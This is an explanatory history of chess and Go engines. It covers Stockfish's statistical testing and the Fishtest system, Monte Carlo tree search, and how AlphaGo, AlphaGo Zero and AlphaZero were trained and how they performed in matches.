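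The number of games needed for a 2-point gain depends on how many are drawn. A test of December 2013, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20131230-0027*, ended with 6,402 wins, 6,203 losses and 27,019 draws, so 68% of the games were draws. At that rate, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of √(0.32 × 0.5²), or 0.283 points. For the 95% margin of error to be no larger than the expected gain of 0.00288 points per game, the number of games n must be at least

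n = (1.96 × 0.283 / 0.00288)² ≈ 37,000

Heinz's formula, which ignores draws, would give 116,000. But 37,000 games are not really enough, because a change worth 2 points would measure below 2 about half the time by chance, and the developers would then miss it. It takes about 104,000 games to limit the chance of passing a worthless change and the chance of rejecting one worth 2 points to 5% each. The December test measured a gain of 1.74 points, with a margin of error of 1.9. The developers did not need to prove a gain, because they were checking that removing a piece of code did no harm.

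### Stopping a test early

Most proposed changes are clearly useless or harmful long before 104,000 games. A sequential probability ratio test saves the unnecessary games by checking the evidence after each one. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains 2 points and that it gains nothing, and keeps a running total:

total = sum of ln(probability of the result if the gain is 2 / probability if the gain is 0)

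If 68% of games are draws, two equal versions of an engine each win 16%. A version that is 2 Elo points stronger wins 16.29% and loses 15.71%. The test keeps a running total, and each win adds ln(16.29/16), or about 0.018. A loss subtracts about the same amount, and a draw adds nothing. A change to the engine passes if the total reaches 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), and fails if it falls to −2.94. These limits give about a 5% chance of passing a change that adds no strength, and about a 5% chance of failing one that adds 2 points.

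With these settings, a change that makes the engine exactly 2 points stronger needs about 51,000 games on average, half as many as a fixed-length test with the same error rates. A change that makes it 10 points weaker fails after about 5,000. Developers can set the two hypotheses further apart, which makes the test faster but less sensitive to small gains.

A change that greatly improves an engine can pass testing very quickly. In May 2013, Stockfish's developers added a table of moves that had previously refuted particular enemy moves, so that the engine could try them first. The change passed its test after 2,803 games, with 596 wins and 483 losses, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20130513-1748*. That score implies a gain of about 14 Elo points, though a test that stops as soon as the results look good enough tends to exaggerate the gain.

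### Fishtest

Gary Linscott created Fishtest, Stockfish's public testing system, in early 2013. A contributor submits a change, and volunteers' computers download the versions with and without it, play them against each other and send back the results. One change, the table of refutations, had to pass first in games with 15 seconds per side and a little extra time per move, then in games with 60 seconds. If each stage lets through 5% of worthless changes and the results are independent, one in 400 worthless changes passes both. According to Chess for All Ages (2015), the system also applies a chi-squared test to the results before accepting them as reliable.

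Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's main developers, saw Fishtest as the third step in opening up the engine. First, Glaurung's author had published the code of each release. Then Stockfish's developers had published every change as they made it. Now anyone could also see which ideas had failed. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, the forum discussion where Linscott presented the system, Houdart was less impressed, writing that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, and that the hard part was thinking of ideas that made a program stronger. Linscott agreed that finding ideas was the hard part, but replied that running tests on several computers took a lot of work, which Fishtest would remove.

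By April 2015 volunteers had donated more than 250 years of processor time and run over 165 million games, at about 48 seconds per game. That is a little over 200,000 games a day, only about twice what Houdart expected from two servers, though the games may have differed in length. Donated computing time therefore seems a weaker explanation for Stockfish's rise than the number of people using that time to test ideas. Adam's CC Pages' *Stockfish Progression* later counted more than 900 developers and testers and over 15,000 ideas, tested with 600 years of processor time. Each idea took an average of about two weeks on one processor, so a programmer with a single home computer could have tested only about 25 a year.

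Stockfish gained about 120 points in the first year of Fishtest, according to Chess for All Ages. Adam Hair measured a larger gain by playing 57 versions of Stockfish against one another, with 100 games per pair and 159,600 in total. The February 2014 version was rated 216 points higher than the February 2013 version. Every version ran on one processor core with the same time limit, so faster hardware did not contribute to this gain. Because Hair's versions played only one another, the 120 points are a better guide to Stockfish's progress against other engines.

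Hair's test is more useful for comparing one year with the next. After gaining 216 points in the first year, Stockfish gained 84, 80 and about 90 in the next three, each with an error of several points. Perhaps the first year's gain was so large because the developers could finally test settings they had previously had to guess. Progress had not slowed further by February 2017, even though the engine was by then far stronger than any human who could have advised its developers.

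Open development also helped Stockfish's rivals. Programmers of other engines could read its code and see which ideas had passed testing, and according to Adam's CC Pages, Fishtest had a definite effect on their work. No engine in these years led the others by as much as Rybka had. At the end of 2016, Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo were close together at the top. The newest official Stockfish was version 8, which AlphaZero played a year later.

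## Go up to early 2017: from hand-written rules to AlphaGo

### Why chess methods failed

In the years when chess programs caught up with Kasparov, the best Go programs still lost to people who gave them enormous handicaps. One reason is that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even if alpha-beta search always tried the best move first, it would have to evaluate about 490 trillion Go positions to look 12 plies ahead. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a single move would have taken four weeks.

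The number of moves can't be the whole explanation, because programs were also weak at Go on a smaller board of 9 by 9 lines. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, put the number of possible positions on this board at about 10⁴⁰, fewer than the 10⁵⁰ in chess. They considered evaluation the biggest obstacle.

A chess program can get a usable first estimate of who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go, the stones are all alike, and counting territory works only when the game is practically over. The simplest evaluation gives a player one point for each stone and for each empty intersection that only that player's stones touch. This count is correct once the players have filled the board enough that no intersection could be disputed. Bouzy and Cazenave found that a program playing itself takes about 720 moves to reach that point. People stop after about 250 because they can see which stones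 can't avoid capture.

To evaluate a position earlier, a program has to work out which groups of stones will survive. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Finding out whether a group can make two eyes, or connect to a safe neighbour, may require a separate search, and misjudging one large group can make the program wrong about who is winning.

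### Programs written by hand

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess, and depend more on judgment". The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes him and names Albert Zobrist's 1968 program as probably the first Go program, though Bouzy and Cazenave list one by D. Lefkovitz from 1960. Zobrist's program treated each stone as a source of influence that faded with distance. Influence was positive for one colour and negative for the other, and the program added it up at every point. It beat an absolute beginner.

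Bruce Wilcox's 1970s program divided the board into zones and reasoned about groups of stones instead of single stones. Goliath, the leading program around 1990, relied on a large collection of patterns that suggested moves. By the late 1990s the best programs combined all these methods with small local searches. One of them, Handtalk, earned a Japanese diploma for 3 kyu, a respectable amateur rank, by winning its games against human opponents.

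In 1998, however, the professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk despite giving it a handicap of more than 20 stones. Martin Müller, a Go programmer, beat another leading program, Many Faces of Go, at 29 stones. At one stone per rank, a program that needs 29 stones against a strong amateur is a beginner. Opponents who knew a program's weaknesses could steer the game towards them, so a rank earned against unprepared players greatly overstated its strength.

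### Random games as an evaluation

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that evaluated positions by playing random games. According to Coulom's *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (2009), nobody took it seriously at first, but a group in Paris that included Bouzy and Cazenave took up the idea around 2000. Their programs played random moves for both sides until the game ended, counted the score, and repeated this many times. The evaluation was the share of games a player won. Each game was absurd, but the player with the safer groups tended to win more of them. The method needed hardly any knowledge of Go beyond a rule against filling one's own eyes, because counting stones and territory is reliable at the end of such a game.

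Estimating a winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 random games, or about two seconds at the 5,000 games a second that Coulom gives for the full board. Random players also miss refutations, which is a worse problem. If a move loses to just one of the opponent's 200 possible replies, a random opponent will find that reply about once in 200 games, and the move will look excellent.

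### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom's solution, in 2006, was to let the results of the random games guide a search. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described a program that stores a small tree of moves near the current position and adds to it as the results come in. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, divide the process into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

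1. It starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing the highest-scoring move for the player whose turn it is.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it plays random moves to the end of the game. This part is the roll-out.
3. It adds the result to the totals for every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

The score in the first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed this formula, also in 2006:

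score = wins / visits + c × √(ln(total visits) / visits)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the program visits a move more often, and the constant c sets its size. Gelly and colleagues illustrate the method with a small tree in which the program has tried three moves a total of 11 times. If c is 1, the scores are:

| Move | Wins / visits | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
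| A | 0 / 1 | 0.000 | 1.549 | 1.549 |
| B | 6 / 7 | 0.857 | 0.585 | 1.442 |
| C | 2 / 3 | 0.667 | 0.894 | 1.561 |

The program tries C next, even though B has the best record. If C loses, its score falls to 1.288, and A has the highest score, 1.576. If A loses too, its score falls to 1.132 and the program goes back to B. Poor moves get few visits, but the program never rules them out. The program likewise visits strong replies more often, so a refutation that random players would usually miss soon dominates the average. With unlimited time, the method is certain to find the best move.

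### Fast progress, then slower

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, was at first weaker than GNU Go, a free program of the older kind. On the 9 by 9 board, it won 25% of their games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen, so more computing time helped. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board would work at full size. With search alone, Crazy Stone was indeed very weak there, playing at about 30 kyu, a beginner's rank.

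Crazy Stone became stronger by learning from human games which moves players tend to make in particular local patterns. It used this knowledge to make its random games more realistic and to examine the most likely moves first. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) reported that the program held a rank of 2 kyu on KGS, an online Go server, by November 2007. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes, but neither search alone nor human patterns alone had produced a program this strong.

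A French program, MoGo, also learned more from each random game. A good point on a Go board often stays good for many moves, so when judging a move, MoGo counted every game in which the player used that point, even much later. In the small tree above, Black opened with move A only once and lost. But Black played at that point sooner or later in nine of the games and won seven of them.

The best programs before Monte Carlo tree search were ranked 6 kyu on KGS. By early 2011 Zen, a Japanese program, had reached 4 dan, which put it among the top 5% of the server's 30,000 or so ranked players. That is nine ranks in less than five years. Zen gained one more rank later in 2011, but no program reached 6 dan until Crazy Stone did in 2014.

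Handicap games against professionals show a similar slowdown. MoGo first won with nine stones in 2008. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with four in 2012 and Kobayashi Koichi with three in March 2016. These are single games against different opponents, but they are consistent with the ranks. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that many researchers blamed the slowdown on a shortage of Go knowledge.

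### Networks that predicted human moves

Crazy Stone's patterns predicted an expert's next move 35% of the time. In late 2014 two groups independently did much better with deep neural networks. Such a network passes the board through many layers of simple calculations. The first layers respond to small arrangements of stones, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The network then outputs the probability of a move at each of the 361 points. For each position from a human game, the training program slightly adjusts the calculations to make the human's move more probable.

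The eight-layer network in Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) predicted 44% of expert moves. Maddison and colleagues' twelve-layer network predicted 55%, about the same as the 52% that one of them, a 6 dan amateur, predicted on a sample of the positions. Their network beat GNU Go in 97% of games by playing its most probable move, without any search. It won 47% of games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 random games per move, but only 11% when Pachi simulated 100,000.

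The network could also imitate players of different strengths, because its training data included each player's rank. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when set to play like a 1 dan and 68% when set to play like a 9 dan. The group improved on imitation alone by adding a tree search with 100,000 random games per move. This combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

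Several members of that group then built AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training.

The first stage produced a policy network, which assigns a probability to each move. It learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The best version predicted 57.0% of expert moves, but it was too slow to be useful in a search. The version AlphaGo used in matches predicted 55.4%, hardly more than the 2014 network.

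In the second stage, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the network learns from results instead of examples. After one day, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without searching, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi.

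The third stage trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, which gave Go programmers the good evaluation without search that they had lacked since the 1960s. DeepMind first trained the network on the human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. KGS had far too few human games to use only one position from each, so DeepMind generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each of those. The errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

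### How AlphaGo searched

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search with a different bonus:

bonus = 5 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, so the search started with moves that a strong human might play. When it reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one roll-out. The roll-outs were only partly random, because a much simpler predictor, trained on another eight million human positions, chose the moves. It predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time, but it needed two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

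Silver and colleagues tested versions of AlphaGo with various parts removed, at five seconds per move on a machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. They rated the versions on a scale where the European champion, Fan Hui, is at 2908.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without roll-outs | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone (2015), for comparison | 1929 |
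| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
| Search with roll-outs only | 1457 |

Removing any of the three parts lowered the program's rating by at least 470 points. The gaps between the weakened versions are less certain. The version without the value network was rated 239 points above the one without roll-outs, which implies an expected score of 80%, but it won only 61% of their direct games.

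AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware. With one GPU instead of eight, its rating fell to 2181. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, reached 3140 and beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

### What the human games contributed

In these tests, the version of AlphaGo without the value network had learned only from human games, which were used to train its policy network and its roll-out predictor. It was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone, though it ran on more powerful hardware, and about 490 points weaker than Fan Hui. The value network, which learned from self-play, added another 474 points. On a single machine, human games and search therefore closed about half of the gap between the older programs and Fan Hui, and self-play closed the rest.

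The network that learned by reinforcement through self-play began as a copy of the one trained to imitate people. The imitation network also chose the opening moves in the games used to train the value network. AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind used the stronger, self-taught network in its search instead of the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one.

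Two parts of AlphaGo had nevertheless gone beyond imitating humans. The value network learned to judge positions from the results of games that no human had played, and the search could reject the move a human would choose. Adding the search and the value network to the policy network raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,400 points.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its networks selected positions better and evaluated them more accurately.

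In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a 9 dan professional and one of the best players of his generation, in Seoul. It won the first three games and the fifth. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. The move surprised the professional commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would play there was about one in 10,000.

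The bonus formula shows how AlphaGo could still find and choose such a move, even though human games determined where it searched first. After a million visits in total, an untried move with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.5, while a move with P = 0.3 and 10,000 visits has a bonus of only 0.15. The search will therefore eventually try the unlikely move unless the other move's results are clearly better, and will return to it if it does well.

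Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move, which he wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo won the other four games, so a program could beat one of the world's best players and still misjudge a position badly.

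### Master and Ke Jie

Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against leading professionals, including Ke Jie, on two Asian Go servers, where it played mostly under the name Master. If the games were independent and all the opponents equally strong, this record would imply, with 95% confidence, an expected score of at least 95%, or a lead of at least about 500 Elo points. However, the games were fast, which probably favoured the computer.

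Ke played AlphaGo at a slower pace in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 and lost 3–0. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. This doesn't mean the game was close, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Ten years earlier, Coulom had seen Crazy Stone win by half a point and lose by a lot for the same reason.

David Silver, who led the project, told an audience in Wuzhen that this version had trained entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, Okun reported for the American Go Association. Silver said AlphaGo's own games were by then the best data available. Human games still had an indirect influence because the earlier versions had learned from them, and DeepMind later wrote that Master's training had also begun with human games. Only AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, trained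 without any human games.

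## Learning without human games: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 and 2018

### One network and the rules of Go

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and played at random. DeepMind gave it a single network with two outputs, in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. One output is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (the 361 points, or a pass). The other is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's input is the stones in the current position and the previous seven, plus whose turn it is. AlphaGo's networks had also received facts that programmers thought useful, such as how many empty points each group of stones touched.

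The new network was also much deeper. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a version with 19 "residual blocks" and a larger one with 39. Each block is a pair of layers with a shortcut around it, so it only has to learn a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the larger network had 79 layers. Maddison's group used a twelve-layer network in 2014.

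### How the network guides the search

AlphaGo Zero searches much as AlphaGo did, but without roll-outs. At each step down the tree, it chooses the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The second term is AlphaGo's bonus. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the move, "total visits" is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Q is new. It is the average of the network's forecasts for the positions the search has reached through the move, from the point of view of the player making the move.

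When the search reaches a new position, the network supplies a forecast and a set of move probabilities. The search stores the probabilities and includes the forecast in the average for each move that led to the position. It does this 1,600 times before each move.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position with three sensible moves, and c is 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
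| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.198 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.397 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −0.20 | −0.109 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the positions after B have a better average evaluation, so the search tries B next. If the three moves' averages stay as they are, after 1,600 visits A will have about 114, B about 1,476 and C still 10, so AlphaGo Zero would play B.

### How the search trains the network

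In training, AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each game and searches before every move. In the opening it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ, and later it plays the most visited move. Every position in a finished game then becomes a training example, with the visit counts and the final result as the right answers. Training adjusts the network to lower this quantity:

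loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) × ln p(m) + k × ‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- v is the network's forecast of that result.
- π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to move m.
- p(m) is the probability that the network gave move m before the search, and Σ adds up the terms for all the moves.
- θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Multiplied by a small constant k, it discourages extreme weights, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its examples.

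In the position above, the search gives A, B and C shares of 7%, 92% and 1%. With the network's original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the second term is 1.16. It falls to 0.29, the lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities come to match the search's shares exactly. If the network's forecast was 0.2, the first term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost.

A Go board can be rotated or reflected in eight ways without changing the game, so each position provided eight training examples. After 25,000 games, DeepMind played the newly trained network against the old one for 400 games and replaced the old one only if the new one won at least 55%. If the two were equally strong, the new one would score that high only about one time in 40. Like Stockfish's developers, DeepMind needed only an older version to test against, but the changes came from training rather than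 from programmers.

### Why search can act as the teacher

Without search, a network has to judge a move from a single position, whereas search applies the same network to hundreds of later positions, where the move's consequences are easier to see. For example, the network may not predict that a move will lose a large group, but may still evaluate the group as lost six moves later. The search uses that later evaluation to revise its estimate of the first move, and training adjusts the network to produce the revised estimate without search. The next search uses the improved network and can find subtler mistakes.

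The results of finished games correct the network's forecasts, and the rules determine those results without any expert's help. Without this correction, training on wrong forecasts would not improve the network. At first its forecasts are worthless, and presumably it learns to judge positions near the end of a game before it can judge earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes search as improving the policy and self-play with search as evaluating it.

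AlphaGo's self-play in 2016 did not use search to judge individual moves, so it rewarded even the winner's bad moves and relied on a very large number of games to average out the errors. AlphaGo Zero's search could identify a winner's move as a mistake.

The larger network, fully trained, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played its most probable move, so search added 2,130 points. But the network had already learned a great deal from earlier searches. Without search, it was only about 90 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using a full search and 176 GPUs, and more than 1,500 points above AlphaGo's 2016 policy network, which had learned from human moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives the original AlphaGo a rating of about 2,200 without search, but that figure seems to be for a version that searched without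 roll-outs.

### AlphaGo Zero's results

DeepMind trained the smaller network for three days. According to an online summary of its paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours to surpass the version that beat Lee Sedol. That version had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the difference in strength. If the games were independent, however, it implies with 95% confidence that AlphaGo Zero's expected score was at least 97%, equivalent to a lead of at least 600 Elo points.

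After 40 days of training, the larger network beat Master 89–11, with two hours of thinking time for each side. The exact ratings below come from the same summary, and Master's rating and the hardware details come from Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*. TPUs are processors that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
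| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | about 4,800 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days (October 2017) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

The gap of about 385 points between Zero and Master predicts a score of 90% for Zero, which is close to the match result. The effect of that gap against human players is much harder to estimate because Master had already won all 60 of its online games against professionals. Ratings above AlphaGo Lee's therefore depend almost entirely on games between DeepMind's own programs.

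### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in its network, search and training, so the 100–0 score can't show how much training without human games mattered. DeepMind therefore trained a second network, similar in architecture to AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves and results of expert games from the KGS server. Both networks played using the same search. *Neural Networks for Chess* describes three comparisons between them.

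| Test | Ahead at first | Ahead later |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Human games | Self-play, after about 20 hours |
| Predicting who won professional games | Human games | Self-play, after about 15 hours |
| Predicting a professional's next move | Human games | Human games throughout |

The network trained on human games led early because it had examples of good moves from the start, while the self-play network was still learning from games between nearly random players. But the human games did not improve as training went on. The network trained on them levelled off at a rating of about 3,500 after some 40 hours, and the self-play network went on to more than 4,000.

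The 3,500 rating was well above the 2,908 that DeepMind had given the professional Fan Hui in 2016. The two ratings appear to be on the same scale, because DeepMind's 2016 and 2017 ratings for the version of AlphaGo that beat him differ by only four points. Imitating human games, combined with search, was therefore enough to play much better than a professional. In 2016, the version of AlphaGo that had learned only from human games was rated 2,416. The new version trained on the same kind of data was rated about 1,100 points higher, roughly twice the further gain from self-play. The hardware may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over its predecessors probably came from its better network rather than from learning without human games.

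The prediction tests help explain what the self-play network had learned. It had never seen a professional game, yet it became better at predicting who would win one, so its knowledge applied to positions that people reach and not just to the peculiar positions of its own games. But it was worse at predicting the professionals' next moves. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the DeepMind researchers' conclusion that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

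The network's poor prediction of expert moves is interesting only because its rating and its forecasts of game results show that it was good at Go. A beginner would also predict professional moves badly. *Neural Networks for Chess* therefore seems to go too far in suggesting that the poor prediction may be better proof of superhuman strength than the match with Lee Sedol.

The two networks also learned from very different amounts of data. DeepMind's 2016 collection from KGS contained 29.4 million positions. AlphaGo Zero played roughly 5 million games in its three-day run, or about a billion positions at 200 moves per game. If it played at a steady pace, it had produced almost ten times as many positions as the 2016 collection by the time it took the lead. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the self-play games' quality from that of their quantity. In practice the two go together,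 because an engine, unlike human players, can produce as many new games as its owner will pay for.

The human-trained network in this test only imitated human games and never learned from its own searches, so the test also did not compare two ways of starting self-play. Master did both and reached a rating of about 4,800, which shows that starting from human games does not keep an engine near the human level. Zero ended about 385 points higher, but Master also used hand-made input features, so the human start may not have caused any of the difference.

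### The shape of the training curve

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do. At ten hours it still favoured a weak corner sequence. By 19 hours its play showed the basics of influence, territory and which groups can survive. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, though it later replaced this with a variation of its own. A game from hour 70 contained several battles at once and ended in a half-point win for White.

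These stages and the published ratings give a rough idea of how fast AlphaGo Zero improved. Crazy Stone, which played at the level of a strong human amateur, was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo Zero must have been well below that at hour 3, when it played like a beginner. It therefore gained more than 1,800 points between hour 3 and hour 36, or over 55 an hour. In the second 36 hours it gained perhaps 260 to 600 points, or 7 to 17 an hour, depending on whether the estimate uses the plotted curve or the 100–0 score.

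AlphaGo Zero's progress had begun to slow before it passed AlphaGo Lee. At hour 20 it was level with the network trained on human games, at a little under 3,500 Elo, and it needed another 16 hours to reach AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. The steep part of the curve ended somewhere near the level of the best human players. The run used no human games, so they can't have caused the slowdown. It may have happened because crude mistakes are quicker to unlearn than subtle ones, and because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount.

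The 40-day run supports this explanation. The smaller network leveled off above 4,000 Elo, while the larger one, which trained for more than ten times as long, passed 5,000. DeepMind changed both network size and training time, so their separate effects are unknown, but the first plateau was not a limit of the game. Progress was still much slower at that level. If the larger network took two days to pass AlphaGo Lee, it gained the next 1,446 points at about 38 a day, which is less than it would have gained in an hour when it played like a weak amateur.

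### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, AlphaZero, which differed from AlphaGo Zero in a few ways. It predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws. It did not use rotations and reflections, which would change the meaning of a chess position. It also skipped the 400-game test and always generated games with the latest network.

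Chess programs had learned from self-play before AlphaZero, and one, Giraffe, reached roughly the strength of an International Master in 2015. But those programs used alpha-beta search, and their networks were too slow to compete with simple, fast evaluations. Monte Carlo tree search had done even worse in chess. Silver and colleagues suggest that neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search worked better together because the search averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search relies on the single position at the end of the best line, so one large error can decide the move.

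AlphaZero passed Stockfish 8 after four hours of training and trained for nine hours in total. Stockfish 8 was already far above the best human players, so AlphaZero must have gone through the whole human range in less than four hours. AI Impacts read its final rating from a small graph as just under 3,500. Its rating rose much less in the last five hours than in the first four, which may be partly because frequent draws limit rating gaps.

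### The hardware behind the hours

During those four hours, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to play the same games. Over the full nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, with 800 visits and about 0.04 seconds for each move. On average, each TPU finished a game in under four seconds.

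DeepMind reported only that it had used GPUs to train AlphaGo Zero's network, but the hardware needed for self-play can be estimated from AlphaZero's speed. AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds for 800 visits in Go. At that speed, playing 5 million games of 200 moves, with 1,600 visits per move, would take about 1,500 TPUs three days.

The time AlphaZero took to reach a given level in Go also varied between two runs that each used 5,000 TPUs for self-play. In the 2017 preprint, it passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives 30 hours but only 74,000 steps. That run took 13 days in all, and the resulting engine won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

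### One training run and the history of a field

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and surpassed AlphaGo Lee after about 36 hours of training. Grace counts more than 30 years for Go programs as a whole to get from beginner level to superhuman play. These figures aren't directly comparable, because during those decades people discovered tree search and learned how to train deep networks, and hardware became vastly faster. AlphaGo Zero's training began with all of that in place, and the 36 hours also exclude the time DeepMind spent designing the program.

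During a training run, the method and the rate of computing stay roughly constant, so the curve shows how much more training that method needs to reach each new level. Both change as a field develops, and a plateau may end when somebody has a better idea, which nobody can predict from a training curve that has flattened. Go programs, for example, stalled at about 5 or 6 dan until researchers added neural networks.

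DeepMind's successive versions of AlphaGo better reflect how a field progresses, though they all come from one laboratory. They gained about 2,040 Elo points in the two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, mostly after the win over Lee Sedol. The gain came from new networks and training methods as well as longer training runs.

### The first match against Stockfish

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 in 2017, won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 games with White and three with Black. The score of 64–36 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish 70 million.

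The conditions drew immediate criticism. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement copied in Pineta's forum post *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put much work into making the engine recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, but this was useless when each engine had exactly one minute per move. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, made the same point in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), noting that nearly all competitions give each player a total time for the game.

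Stockfish also ran 64 parallel searches with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Chess for All Ages (2018) lists two further complaints, that Stockfish had no opening book and no endgame tables. The preprint describes both as usual parts of a chess program but does not specify whether Stockfish had them in the match. Stockfish 8 was also a year old by then, and the engine was gaining some 80 or 90 points a year in Hair's tests of one version against another. AlphaZero's lead over the latest version at the time might have been small.

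### The second match

DeepMind ran a much longer match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in early 2018 and published the results that December. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish could vary how much time it spent on each move. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and a full set of endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) gives the score as 574½–425½.

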